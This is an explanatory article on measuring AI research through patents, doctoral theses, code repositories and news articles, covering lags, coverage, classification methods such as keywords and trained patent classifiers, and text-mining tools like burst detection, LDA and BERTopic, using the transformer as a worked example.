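# Tracking AI Research Through Patents, Theses, Code and News: What the Counts Show and Where They Mislead

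## What do patents, theses, code repositories and news articles record about a research field?

Bibliometrics is the statistical study of publications and other documents to describe research. Researchers count documents, sort them by subject, year and country, and trace the references between them. In 1917, Francis Cole and Nellie Eales charted the literature of comparative anatomy. They favoured the publication as a unit because it is distinct and lasting, and because one can usually find out who made it, when and where. Jakob Schmookler used patent counts in the 1950s to follow technological change in particular industries, and in the 1960s Eugene Garfield's Science Citation Index let researchers count citations on a large scale.

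Nobody can count ideas or a laboratory's skill, so analysts count a proxy, something they expect to rise and fall with them. The usual proxy for scientific work is the research paper. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey from a Stanford University institute (Stanford HAI, 2026), counted about 258,000 publications on artificial intelligence (AI) within computer science for 2024. But a paper marks only the moment when researchers announce a result to their colleagues. Patents, doctoral theses, software and newspaper articles come from partly different people, who produce them for other reasons and at other stages of the work.

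### Who makes the four records, and why

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for 20 years from the filing date and only in the territory of the office that issued it. In exchange, the owner must disclose how the invention works, which gives analysts something to count. A company first files an application that describes the invention and lists its claims, the exact things over which it wants exclusive rights. An examiner checks that the invention is new and not obvious. The office then refuses the application or grants the patent, typically two to eight years after filing.

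A patent applies only where it is granted, so a company that wants wider protection files again elsewhere, which it can do for twelve months without losing its original filing date. All the patent documents, in any country, that protect one invention form a patent family. *Counting Patent Data*, a handbook from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, covers patent numbers, then first filings, then families. That order makes sense because the number of families is close to the number of inventions, while the number of documents also grows each time an owner files in another country.

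Many inventions never reach a patent office. The *Patent Statistics Manual* (2009) from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, is the main reference for this kind of work and collects the survey evidence. In 1994, American firms reported applying for patents on 52% of their product inventions but only 33% of their process inventions. They ranked secrecy and getting to market first as the most effective ways to profit from a new product. A 2006 survey of applicants to the European Patent Office found that about half of inventions became patents, from about 25% in biotechnology to about 70% in audio, video and electronics. These surveys predate modern AI, so their percentages do not apply to it. But AI firms probably also leave many inventions unpatented, because a new way of training a model is a process that a firm can use for years without showing it to anyone.

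A doctoral thesis is a long research report that a student writes to earn a doctorate and that examiners must approve. The university library usually stores it in an online repository with its author, title, year and abstract, and national catalogues collect these entries. Each thesis records both a piece of research and the end of several years of training, so a count of theses is also a rough count of newly qualified researchers. That count misses people who do research without a doctorate and students who leave for a company before finishing. It also overlaps with the count of papers, since many theses include articles the student has already published.

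Code is much easier to publish because no examiner or editor has to approve it. A code repository is a project's folder of software together with the history of its changes, and anyone can open one in minutes on GitHub, the largest hosting site and the one where most analysts look. A researcher may open a repository to let others check a result, a company to draw developers to its tools, and a student to hand in homework. Stanford HAI counted 5.58 million AI projects on GitHub in 2025, but only 206,880 of them, under 4%, had ten or more stars, which users give to bookmark projects they like. Some of the most important code is never published. Of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 on the list that Stanford HAI uses, developers withheld the training code for 80.

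A news corpus is a set of articles from chosen outlets over a chosen period, which an analyst usually draws from a commercial archive or collects from the web. Editors want an occasion for a story, such as a product launch, a lawsuit or a scientist with a good quotation. The number of articles therefore tracks public attention, and research appears only when somebody outside the field has a reason to care. The choice of outlets also affects what the corpus contains. A corpus of national newspapers, for example, will miss what the technology press covered months earlier.

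### Five sources of distortion

The most obvious problem is lag, the time between doing a piece of work and its appearance in a given record. Patent offices generally keep an application secret for its first 18 months, and the patent data in Stanford HAI's 2026 survey stop at 2024. Lag distorts the latest years of a chart most, because documents for those years are still arriving. The line falls even when the work is growing, an effect statisticians call truncation.

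Coverage is the share of the relevant documents that a database contains. Stanford HAI counts projects on GitHub but not on Gitee or GitCode, two hosting sites that Chinese developers often use, and it warns that its figures probably understate China's share. OpenAlex, the database it uses for publications, lists only about 760 AI dissertations for 2024, compared with 124,000 journal articles. Universities worldwide almost certainly produced many more dissertations than that. Coverage can also change from year to year. The share of AI publications with no identifiable country rose to 39.3% in 2024, which Stanford HAI attributes to changes in the descriptive data. The American share of publications fell by three percentage points that year, and missing addresses may account for some of the fall.

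Classification means deciding whether a document is about AI. An analyst can search for keywords, use the subject codes that patent examiners assign, or train software to sort the texts. Each method wrongly includes some documents and misses others, so two careful teams can report quite different totals for the same year.

The counts also reflect people's incentives for producing the documents. The OECD describes "patent flooding" in electronics, where a firm files applications on small variations of one invention to keep rivals out and gain a stronger position in licensing talks. In a 2005 survey cited in the OECD's manual, owners held 18.7% of patents unused in order to block competitors and simply left a further 17.4% unused. When incentives change, the counts change too, even if the research stays the same. The OECD notes that companies became more willing to patent after governments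 strengthened patent rights from the early 1980s. Similarly, a university that expands its doctoral programme produces more theses, and programmers who expect employers to look at their GitHub pages have a reason to post more code.

The last distortion comes from the analyst's choice between raw counts and shares. Applications at the United States patent office rose by an average of 7% a year between 1995 and 2005. At that rate, a field that only kept pace with the others would nearly double its count in ten years, and a chart of the raw numbers would look like a boom. Dividing each count by the total for the same year and source gives a normalised share, which would stay flat in this case. However, a share depends heavily on its denominator. AI made up 40.9% of the computer science publications in OpenAlex in 2024, but the same papers would be a much smaller share of all scientific publications.

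### One invention in all four records

The transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, appears with a date in each of these records. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. Earlier networks read a sentence one word after another, which made training slow. The transformer processes all positions at once using attention, a calculation that weighs how much each word in a passage bears on every other. On a standard English-to-German test, it beat the previous best by more than two points, scoring 28.4 on BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's translation matches human ones. Google's patent dates the paper to 12 June 2017.

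The patent record starts twenty days before the paper, with a provisional application of 23 May 2017, a brief American filing that reserves a date. *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), a patent that traces its origin to that filing, lists the paper's eight authors as its inventors. A second provisional application followed on 4 August. Google filed an international application on 23 May 2018, a year after the first filing, and a full American application that June. The documents were not opened to the public until 29 November 2018, according to the official record of a Canadian patent (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2023). The first American patent was granted on 22 October 2019, according to the inventor listing on Patent Leaderboard's *Ashish Teku Vaswani* page. The second was granted on 21 July 2020 and the Canadian one on 10 October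 2023. Google filed another application in the same patent family in January 2024, also titled *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2024).

The year in which the transformer appears on a chart depends on which date the analyst uses. WIPO's *Industrial Property Statistics Glossary* dates patent families by first filing and grants by the day of grant. Under those rules, a chart of families shows the transformer once, in 2017, while a chart of grants shows it in 2019, 2020 and 2023. The title, abstract and claims of the 2020 patent never use the word "transformer". They describe a "sequence transduction neural network" with "self-attention" layers. Searching those sections for "transformer" would therefore miss one of the best-known inventions in AI and return patents on electrical equipment. The examiners' subject codes work better here because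 they place the patent under neural networks.

Google released code for the transformer a week after the paper, as part of an open-source toolkit that Kaiser (2017) announced on 19 June 2017 in *Accelerating Deep Learning Research with the Tensor2Tensor Library*. Kaiser reported that a small version of the model reached a BLEU score of 24.9 after one day of training on a single graphics processor, so an outsider with modest equipment could try the idea at once, which no patent or thesis could have made possible. The toolkit also held models from two other recent papers, datasets and several older designs, but a count of repositories would record all of it as one project whose name does not mention the transformer.

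The technology press was almost as quick. MyBroadband's *Google Tensor2Tensor to speed up deep learning research* (2017) listed the paper among the toolkit's contents on 20 June, and on 31 August Uszkoreit's *Transformer* (2017) presented the design to a wider audience on Google's research blog. General and business readers heard about it much later. In *Fortune*, Vanian (2022) described the race to build ever larger language models and interviewed Aidan Gomez, one of the paper's eight authors, who had by then moved to the start-up Cohere. In a column carried by Advisor Perspectives (2023), Llion Jones, another of the eight, explained himself to strangers in five seconds by saying he had worked on "the 'T' in ChatGPT". That explanation depends on people already knowing ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, more than five years after the paper. Two articles can't show when wide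 coverage began, which would take a month-by-month tally of a news corpus.

Theses are the hardest to date, because nobody registers them in order of priority as patent offices do with applications. A student who took up the transformer late in 2017 and needed three or four years would have finished in 2020 or 2021, while one who was nearly done might have added a chapter on it by 2018. *Enhancing Neural Machine Translation of Low-Resource Languages*, a doctoral thesis on languages with little training text, appeared in March 2024. It draws on the student's earlier finding that transformers work well for translation from English to Irish, which had been published as a paper in 2021, three years before the thesis.

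| Date | Trace of the transformer | Distance from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2017 | First patent filing, not yet public | 20 days before |
| 12 June 2017 | Research paper | – |
| 19 June 2017 | Open-source code | 7 days |
| 20 June 2017 | Item in the technology press | 8 days |
| 29 November 2018 | Patent documents open to the public | 1.5 years |
| 22 October 2019 | First American patent grant | 2.4 years |
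| 15 February 2022 | *Fortune* article on language models | 4.7 years |
| 13 July 2023 | Column on the paper's authors | 6.1 years |
| 10 October 2023 | Canadian patent grant | 6.3 years |
| March 2024 | Doctoral thesis on translation | 6.7 years |

These different delays make it risky to overlay charts of the four records by calendar year. Theses from 2024 mostly reflect subjects that students chose around 2020, while patents granted in 2024 were filed in several different years. Repositories from 2024 include projects begun the same week they were posted.

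## How do analysts decide that a document is about AI?

Every count of AI documents depends on a rule for selecting them. Any rule can miss AI documents and select unrelated ones. A patent search for "transformer", for example, would miss AI patents that don't use the word and return patents on electrical equipment. Analysts measure the two errors separately. Precision is the share of selected documents that are about AI, and recall is the share of all AI documents that the rule selects. If a search returns 100 patents, of which 80 concern AI, and misses another 120 AI patents, its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is 53% here and always lies closer to the lower figure.

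To calculate these figures, someone must first read a sample of documents and decide which ones are about AI. Because this is slow, analysts usually test a rule on a few hundred documents before running it on millions.

### Keyword lists

The simplest rule is to count a document if it contains at least one term from a list. Building the list takes most of the effort. Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024), in *Oil & Water?*, wanted to find every paper that engages with AI in any way, across 20 academic fields. They began with a few terms, such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". Then they trained word2vec on a large collection of AI papers. This program turns each word into a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. For each starting term, they added the ten words with the most similar numbers. AI researchers at three institutions removed misleading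 terms and added missing ones, and the team repeated the expansion and pruning twice more.

Short or general terms can have other meanings, so the team left out "hyperparameter" and "convolutional", which statisticians and mathematicians use for things unrelated to AI, and "ML", which also stands for millilitre.

Using their finished list of terms, Duede and colleagues found that the share of AI-engaged papers grew about thirteenfold between 1985 and 2022, to nearly 9%. They chose terms that describe AI as researchers now think of it. In the mid-1980s, much of the field still worked on logic and hand-written rules and used a different vocabulary. The list therefore probably misses a larger share of AI papers from 1985 than from 2022, which would exaggerate the growth.

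AI vocabulary also changes within a decade. Gao and Wang (2023), in *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research*, tracked AI phrases in papers up to 2019. "Support vector machine", an older learning method, had become less common, "deep learning" had become more common after a long period of little use, and "generative adversarial network" had only just appeared. An analyst who never updates the search terms will see a false slowdown as researchers adopt new ones.

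### Classification codes, alone and with keywords

Patent examiners assign subject codes, usually from the International Patent Classification (IPC) or the more detailed Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC). These codes let analysts find patents without relying on their wording, as with the transformer patent. But *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither the American nor the Chinese patent office has an official category for AI patents. There are codes for neural networks and for related subjects such as image analysis and speech recognition, but many inventions in image analysis involve no AI.

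WIPO's 2019 search method combines patent classification codes with keywords. It aims to capture core techniques such as deep learning, functions such as vision and language, and fields of use such as health or business. Some codes and keywords are enough to select a patent on their own, while others count only in combination. For example, a broad computing code selects a patent only if its title, abstract or claims also contain a suitable term. A team of patent experts validated the method. The OECD's *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* (2025) also combines CPC codes with keywords, in a method designed to be easy to update as generative AI introduces new terms.

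Classification codes also change. Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring artificial intelligence*, found that recent amendments to the CPC frequently revised codes related to those that WIPO's method uses. The same query may return a different set of patents a few years later.

### Citations to AI papers

Patents cite scientific papers to describe the technology and to distinguish the invention from what was already public. An analyst can therefore count a patent as an AI patent if it cites at least one paper that a literature database files under AI. Hötte and colleagues did this with a database that links American patents to the papers they cite. They kept only links with a high confidence score. At that level, 99.5% of the links are correct and the database catches 93% of the real ones. Those figures measure how well the database matches citations to papers, not how many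 of the selected patents concern AI.

This method cannot find a patent that cites no science, and only about 34% of American patents granted in 2019 cite any. It also picks up patents from fields where inventors borrow AI techniques. About 17% of the patents it selected are linked to the pharmaceutical industry, compared with 1% for each of the other methods the team tried.

### Subject ontologies

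The CSO Classifier sorts research papers using the Computer Science Ontology, a map of the field's topics that records which ones are broader, narrower or equivalent. It first searches a paper's title, abstract and keywords for topic names or close spellings. It then uses word2vec to compare the paper's other words with the topics, so it can assign a topic whose name never appears. Finally, it adds the broader topics for each match, so a paper about one kind of neural network also counts under neural networks and machine learning.

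An analyst can then select everything below "artificial intelligence" on the map without writing a list of terms. The topics come from the map, whereas a topic model derives its own by grouping texts by their vocabulary. But the tool can't assign a topic that nobody has yet put on the map, and this map covers only computer science.

### The AI Patent Dataset

Analysts can also train a program to tell AI documents from others by giving it examples of both. The best-known case is the AI Patent Dataset, which covered 13.2 million American patents and published applications when the US Patent and Trademark Office released it in 2021. The office's researchers trained separate models for eight parts of AI: machine learning, vision, speech, natural language processing, knowledge processing, planning and control, evolutionary computation (methods that imitate natural selection), and AI hardware.

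In *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update*, Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues (2025) explain how the team made the examples. For each part of AI, the team searched four classification systems and kept only the documents that all four returned. These formed a "seed" set of patents that were almost certainly about that part.

To find patents that were almost certainly not about it, they first collected everything connected to the seed set: documents in the same patent families, documents that cited them or that they cited, and the families of those documents. They added patents with codes at least 50 times more common in the seed set than among patents in general, then did another round of citations and families. They drew the "anti-seed" set at random from the patents outside this collection. Manual checks found that about 92% of the examples were in the correct set.

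The models learned from the abstracts, claims and citations of these two sets. Each model gives every document a score between 0 and 1, and in the original dataset a patent counted as AI if its score was above 0.5.

The weakness comes from choosing clear-cut examples. Seeds are obvious cases and anti-seeds are far from AI, so the models were trained on few of the patents in between, which are hard to classify. For the 2023 update, which covers 15.4 million documents, the researchers used active learning. They ran a preliminary model to find the documents whose classification was least certain, and graduate students in AI labelled these by hand, adding 1,147 difficult examples. *Automated Neural Patent Landscaping in the Small Data Regime* (2024) had already combined seeds and anti-seeds with active learning, and reached an F1 score of 0.75 with as few as 24 examples. The 2023 update also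 replaced word2vec with BERT for Patents, a language model adapted to patent text.

The two versions often disagree. Of the documents that at least one version labelled as machine learning, 70% were labelled that way by only one. Pairolero and colleagues took 1,000 documents from 2019 and labelled 229 disagreements by hand. On these, the new version had a precision of 68% and a recall of 79%, against 50% and 21% for the old one. These figures cover only the disputed cases, and both versions should do better on patents where they agree. The new version did worse than the old one on AI hardware. The researchers suspect inconsistent labelling, because applicants often describe AI software as part of a machine, and better general-purpose chips also speed up AI.

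Fang and colleagues are much more critical of the original model, putting its precision at 40.5% and its recall at 37.5%. They trained a newer language model on the same seeds and anti-seeds and report 97.0% precision and 91.3% recall. The comparison probably favors their model because they tested it on the fifth of the seeds and anti-seeds that they had kept out of training, which are easy cases. Their other evidence is more convincing. Patents that only their model selected cite undisputed AI patents more often, and share more vocabulary with them, than patents that only the USPTO's model selected.

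Better training examples may help more than better models. *Data and methods for identifying artificial intelligence-related patents* uses classification codes to clean up the labels before training. It draws on a technique for cases where analysts have confirmed that some documents are about AI, but the rest are a mixture of AI and non-AI documents. The paper reports better results than the USPTO's.

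### Four methods on the same patents

Hötte and colleagues compared four of these approaches on every patent the USPTO granted between 1990 and 2019. For the keyword approach, they searched the full text of each patent for terms from a list that Iain Cockburn and colleagues published in 2018, which covers language and reasoning, machine learning, and robotics. The other three approaches were citations to AI papers, WIPO's method, and the original AI Patent Dataset. The table shows how many patents each approach found and how much the yearly number grew over each decade.

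| Method | AI patents, 1990–2019 | Growth, 2000–2009 | Growth, 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 54,145 | 39% | 377% |
| Citations to AI papers | 178,004 | 132% | 91% |
| WIPO's codes and keywords | 158,652 | 121% | 302% |
| USPTO's trained models | 595,047 | 116% | 107% |

The four methods together found about 732,000 patents, but all four agreed on only 10,062 of them, or 1.37%. The largest set is eleven times the size of the smallest. An earlier manuscript of the study, *Measuring artificial intelligence* by Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2024), also contains older figures. It lists 67,187 keyword patents and agreement on 10,859 patents out of 735,565, which it gives as 1.36% but is actually 1.48%. The published totals match the published percentage, although an appendix still has the old keyword count. The counts for the other three methods did not change, and the conclusion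 is the same with either set of figures.

The 1.37% figure makes the disagreement look slightly worse than it is, because sets of such different sizes can't overlap much. Even if the other three methods had accepted every keyword patent, the figure would have been only 7.4%. A fairer measure is the share of the 54,145 keyword patents that all three other methods accepted, which is about 19%. The methods also differ in more than strictness. The USPTO's set is by far the largest, yet it leaves out some 137,000 patents that the other methods found.

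The differences in the growth columns are more worrying for anyone drawing a trend line. AI patenting sped up sharply in the 2010s when counted by keywords or WIPO's method, but grew more slowly than in the previous decade when counted by citations or the USPTO's models. Much of the difference probably comes from what each method counts. The keyword list favours subjects that became prominent after the mid-2000s, especially machine learning, while the USPTO's definition also includes older, more general technologies that were already common.

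Keyword searches also pick up many robot patents. Hötte and colleagues found that four of the more than 40 terms, "machine learning", "neural network", "robot" and "pattern recognition", were enough to identify most of the keyword patents. About 31% of those patents carry a code for industrial operations and transport, compared with 4% in the USPTO's set. The robot maker Fanuc and the carmaker Honda are among the ten largest owners in the keyword set but not in any of the others. Many industrial robots only repeat programmed movements, so a patent that mentions robots may not involve AI. Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso (2026), in *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity*, separated traditional robots from robots with AI functions in patents from 1980 to 2019. They found that the two followed different paths, with patenting of AI-enhanced robots accelerating sharply from the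 early 2010s. A keyword list that includes "robot" combines the two trends.

The method also affects estimates of how much AI invention owes to governments. In the 2010s, about half of the patents in the citation set had public research support, compared with about a fifth in the USPTO's set.

All four methods show AI growing from 1–2% of American patents in the 1990s to between 3% and 17% in 2019, depending on the method. IBM, Microsoft and Google are near the top of every list of owners, and no method shows patents becoming steadily more concentrated in a few firms. Hötte and colleagues suggest the USPTO's data for studying how widely AI has spread, citations for its links with research, and keywords or WIPO's method for the fast-growing core, without trying to choose a best definition. Their data stop in 2019, before large language models changed what most people mean by AI, so the methods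 might agree more or less today.

### How small error rates distort a trend

Even a good classifier can give a bad count when the subject is rare. Suppose 3% of a million patents, or 30,000, are about AI. A classifier with 90% recall would find 27,000 of them. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it would also wrongly select 48,500 of the other 970,000 patents. The total would be 75,500, about two and a half times the true number, and only 36% of the selected patents would be about AI.

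If AI patents double to 6% of the million, the classifier finds 54,000 of the 60,000 real ones and wrongly selects 47,000 others, for a total of 101,000. The classifier's count rises by only 34%, because the number of false positives hardly changes from year to year.

Testing can easily miss this problem. If half the documents in the test set are about AI, the same classifier has a precision of 95%, because there are far fewer non-AI documents to mislabel. This is another reason to be careful with high scores on seed and anti-seed sets. Before trusting a precision figure, a reader should check whether AI was as rare in the test set as it is in the full collection.

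An analyst who knows both error rates can correct the total. The true share is the selected share minus the false-positive rate, divided by the recall minus the false-positive rate. In the first case, that is (7.55% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%), which gives 3%. The correction works across a whole series only if the error rates stay the same, and they probably don't when the field's vocabulary keeps changing.

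Errors can also cancel out. When precision equals recall, the number of wrongly selected documents equals the number missed, so the total is right. Pairolero and colleagues publish their models' raw scores partly for this reason, and suggest a threshold that balances precision and recall. But the total can be right even when many of the selected documents are wrong. If the precision of 40.5% and recall of 37.5% that Fang and colleagues give for the original model held across the whole dataset, there would be 108 real AI patents for every 100 selected. The count would be only about 7% too low, but roughly six in ten of the selected patents would not be about AI. The count might be good enough for a chart of yearly totals, but the list would be a weak basis for studying which companies own AI patents.

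### Developing AI, using it and mentioning it

A keyword search for "deep learning" can return a paper that introduces a new kind of neural network, a paper that uses one to read heart scans and a paper about the ethics of automated diagnosis. The search therefore groups research that develops AI with research that uses or discusses it. Duede and colleagues do this deliberately and call the result "engagement". Gao and Wang go further and treat AI phrases in titles and abstracts as a sign of direct use, across 74.6 million publications. That is reasonable in a field like physics, but less safe in fields where many authors write about AI without using it.

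*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) used a language model to try to separate works that use AI from works that only mention it. The model processed the abstracts of about 228 million works from OpenAlex, published between 1960 and 2024. It first copied out the sentences that describe how the study was done, then listed the methods in those sentences and labelled each one as AI or not. Splitting the task keeps out works that mention AI only in passing. The study counted a work as adopting AI if it had at least one AI method, and measured engagement separately with a list of 60 terms.

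In 2024, AI methods appeared in 10.7% of the works that reported any method in the physical sciences and engineering, 4.4% in the life sciences, 3.8% in the health sciences, and 2.8% in the social sciences and humanities. Engagement with AI exceeds adoption in the physical sciences, which the team attributes to papers that develop AI methods without applying them to a research question. It also exceeds adoption in the social sciences and humanities, probably because scholars there write about AI's effects. The two measures stayed close together until 2002 in the life sciences and 2014 in the health sciences, so for those years a keyword count is a fair substitute for a measure of use.

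The method is less successful at separating the development of AI from its use. A study that builds a new AI tool to solve an engineering problem does both, and Castro-Torres and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to separate. Patents present the same difficulty. Google's transformer patent protects an AI method, while a patent on a crop sprayer that recognises weeds protects a use of AI. The USPTO's models select many patents on uses of AI, which helps explain why their total is so large.

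To check the labels, the team had three coders read each of 911 abstracts. The model's precision on AI methods was 83.0% and its recall 96.2%. The coders agreed on whether a method was AI only 75.4% of the time, so no classifier could match all of them. The model's typical mistakes involved reviews that discussed AI without using it and terms such as "artificial limb".

The team also reports 6.7% false negatives and 0.88% false positives, and concludes that it is unlikely to have overstated the spread of AI. Those two figures appear to have been swapped, because a precision of 83.0% and a recall of 96.2% imply about five false positives for every false negative. About a third of the sample's abstracts came from works that the model had labelled as using AI, a far larger share than in the full collection of 228 million works. The full collection has many more abstracts in which the model could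 overlook AI, so the model's true recall is probably lower than 96.2%.

Relying on abstracts is a bigger source of undercounting, because authors often leave their methods out of them. When the team repeated the analysis on the full text of about 348,000 articles from the journal *PLOS ONE*, they found AI methods in 7.6% of the articles, compared with 2.1% when the model was given only the abstracts. The growth rate also differed. The share of articles in which the model found AI roughly doubled in the full texts, from 5.6% in the years up to 2019 to 12.4% in 2020–2024, but roughly quadrupled in the abstracts, from 1.1% to 4.6%. Castro-Torres and colleagues suggest that authors have begun to describe AI methods in more standard terms, which makes them easier to spot in an abstract.

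## How does text mining turn documents into a trend line?

Analysts with a set of documents about AI usually want to know which subjects within it are growing. The simplest way to find out is to count the documents that contain a term each year. In more elaborate methods, software sorts the words or documents into subjects, and the analyst counts how many fall into each subject each year.

### Counts and shares

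Suppose a term appears in 50 of 1,000 documents in one year and in 120 of 4,000 a few years later. The count has risen by 140%, but the normalised share has fallen from 5% to 3%. The count is the better guide to how many researchers work on a subject, while the share shows whether the subject is becoming a larger part of the field.

In real data, the gap between growth in a topic's paper count and growth in its share can be just as wide. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) extracted topics from 80,814 papers that five leading AI conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025. Papers on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, rose from about 138 a year to 1,202, which they describe as steady compounding growth. But the conferences grew from 2,445 papers to 19,800 over the same years, so the topic's share rose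 only from 5.6% to 6.1%. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, did gain share, from about 1.5% of papers in 2022 to 10.6% in 2025.

Analysts must also decide which terms to merge. Khanbayov and Kurban count 3,720 papers in 2025 whose keywords contain the phrase "language model", but only about 1,296 under the single label "large language models". They count 1,202 papers on reinforcement learning when they include several sub-topics, but only about 595 under the plain label. Comparing the narrow count for language models with the broad one for reinforcement learning would make the two subjects look about the same size.

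### Burst detection

A rising line doesn't show when a surge began or whether it was more than noise. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg published the standard method for this in 2002. It takes in two numbers for each year, the documents that contain the term and the total. In any year the term is either in a normal state, where it appears at its average rate for the whole series, or in a burst state, where it appears at a multiple of that rate. For each year, the software calculates how much better the burst rate fits:

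gain = r × ln(s) + (d − r) × ln((1 − sp) / (1 − p))

Here d is the number of documents, r is the number that contain the term, p is the average rate and s is the multiple, usually 2. The method subtracts γ × ln(n) each time a burst starts and nothing when it ends, where n is the number of years and γ is a setting that is usually 1. It then picks the sequence of states with the highest total gain after these subtractions, which gives each burst a start, an end and a strength.

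Suppose a term appears in 2% of documents over ten years, with 1,000 documents a year. Entering a burst carries a penalty of 2.3. A year with 35 matching documents has a gain of 4.4, so it counts as a burst on its own. A year with 30 has a gain of only 0.8, but three such years in a row add up to 2.4, which just exceeds the penalty. If the analyst sets γ to 2, the penalty doubles to 4.6 and both bursts disappear.

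The method uses yearly totals, so growth in the whole field does not trigger it. Khanbayov and Kurban use a blunter rule, under which a topic "explodes" if its yearly count reaches three times its 2022 level by 2025. The five conferences accepted 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so a topic that just met this threshold in 2025 had raised its share of papers by only about a third.

### Co-word networks

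Counts and bursts treat every term separately. Co-word analysis groups terms that appear in the same documents, on the assumption that they belong to the same line of work. Gargiulo, Fontaine and colleagues (2022), in *A meso-scale cartography of the AI ecosystem*, collected 594 terms from more than 20 online AI glossaries and found them in the titles or abstracts of about 1.09 million papers from 1970 to 2017. They linked two terms whenever a paper contained both, and weighted each link by the number of such papers.

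The result was a dense network of 535 terms and 24,358 links, about 17% of all possible pairs. The team kept only the 3,276 links that were unusually heavy for the terms involved. An algorithm then divided the network into 15 groups with more links inside them than chance would produce. The team named the groups after their most central terms, such as expert systems, speech recognition and deep learning. The trend lines show the number of papers in each group per year. Logic programming faded around 1995, neural networks and data mining then grew quickly, and deep learning later overtook older specialities such as optimisation.

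The analyst chooses the terms, the filter and the grouping algorithm. Like other keyword lists, the glossaries probably cover older vocabulary less well. Gargiulo and colleagues stopped at 2017 because the number of papers in their database fell after that year for no obvious reason. The fall may be due to truncation.

### Latent Dirichlet allocation

A topic model needs no list of terms. The classic one is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003. It ignores word order and rests on an invented story about how people write. Each topic is a list of words with probabilities, and each document has its own mix of topics. To produce each word, the writer picks a topic at random from the document's mix and then picks a word at random from that topic's list. The probability of a word w in a document d is therefore a sum over the K topics:

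P(w | d) = Σ θ(d,k) × φ(k,w), for k = 1 to K

Here θ(d,k) is the share of topic k in document d, and φ(k,w) is the probability of word w within topic k. Suppose a paper is 70% about medical imaging and 30% about language, and "scan" makes up 4% of the words in the imaging topic and 0.1% in the language topic. Each word in the paper then has a 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 0.1% = 2.83% chance of being "scan".

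The topics (φ) and each document's mix of topics (θ) aren't known in advance, so the software searches for the values that best explain the words in the documents. Averaging θ for one topic across all of a year's documents gives one point on that topic's trend line.

The analyst chooses K, the number of topics, and two settings called α and β. These settings control the Dirichlet distributions, which describe how likely different proportions of topics in a document and words in a topic are before the software has seen any text. A low α favours documents with only a few topics, and a low β favours topics with only a few important words.

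Mathew, Agrawal and Menzies (2016), in *Finding Trends in Software Research*, chose K by testing models with 2 to 50 topics on 35,391 papers about software engineering. They fitted each model on 95% of the papers and measured its perplexity on the rest, which is how badly it predicts words it has not seen. A perplexity of 1,000 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1,000 equally likely words. Scores did not improve significantly after ten topics, so they reported ten. When they tuned all three settings together, the best number of topics was 11. They had abstracts for 21,361 papers and only titles for the others.

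### Clusters of embeddings

Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, say that BERTopic, which Maarten Grootendorst published in 2022, has displaced LDA as the standard tool for large collections of text. *Decoding Funded Research* (2025) describes BERTopic's steps. A language model turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers like those that word2vec produces for single words. A program called UMAP shortens the lists while keeping similar documents close together. A second program, HDBSCAN, finds dense groups of documents, and each group becomes a topic. To describe a topic, BERTopic scores each word by multiplying its frequency in the group by ln(1 + A/f), where A is the average number of words per group and f is the word's frequency across all groups, so words that are common everywhere score low.

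The output is a list of keywords for each topic and one topic for each document. A paper on the ethics of medical imaging would count under either ethics or medical imaging, whereas LDA would split it between the two. HDBSCAN also leaves some documents outside every group. If the share of ungrouped documents changes from year to year, all the trend lines shift.

BERTopic can find the number of topics by itself, but the analyst still has many choices to make. *Technical Report on classification of literature related to children speech disorder* (2025) lists typical ones: which language model to use, which common and rare words to remove, which similar groups to merge afterwards, and where to put ambiguous documents.

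### How the analyst's choices change the lines

The number of topics in a model can determine whether a trend is visible. At ACL, the main conference on language processing, Khanbayov and Kurban found that papers on neural machine translation peaked at 64 in 2019 and had been flat since 2022, while papers on large language models rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025. A model with ten topics would probably combine both subjects in one steeply rising line, while one with 200 might separate them. Even a fixed number of topics doesn't guarantee that they will be similar in breadth. In *AI Marker-based Large-scale AI Literature Mining* (2020), Yao, Ye and colleagues criticise a top-ten list of AI topics that placed "machine learning" beside "neural network" and "convolutional neural network", although neural networks are part of machine learning and convolutional networks are one kind of neural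 network.

Two runs on the same documents can produce different topics, because LDA usually starts by assigning words to topics at random and UMAP makes random choices too. Analysts can make a run repeatable by fixing the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices, but a different seed might still produce different topics. It is safer to run the model many times with different seeds and keep only the findings that recur.

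Text cleaning can create or remove a trend. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that papers in the health and life sciences were becoming more alike, especially after 2022, as though language models were making research more uniform. Most of the increase in similarity disappeared when the team removed 105 standard phrases about licences, data and authors' roles, which journals had been adding more often. Cleaning also means dealing with ambiguous terms. For example, Méndez Isla and colleagues excluded "GPT" from pharmacology, where it is a liver enzyme.

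Finally, someone has to name the topics. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos studied AI papers and found one topic whose top terms were "tracking", "tracker", "speaker verification", "front end" and "speaker recognition". It seems to combine following objects in video with identifying voices, so an analyst's choice of name would determine which of the two appeared to be growing. They classified it as computer vision, where it was most over-represented.

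### Comparing and checking topic models

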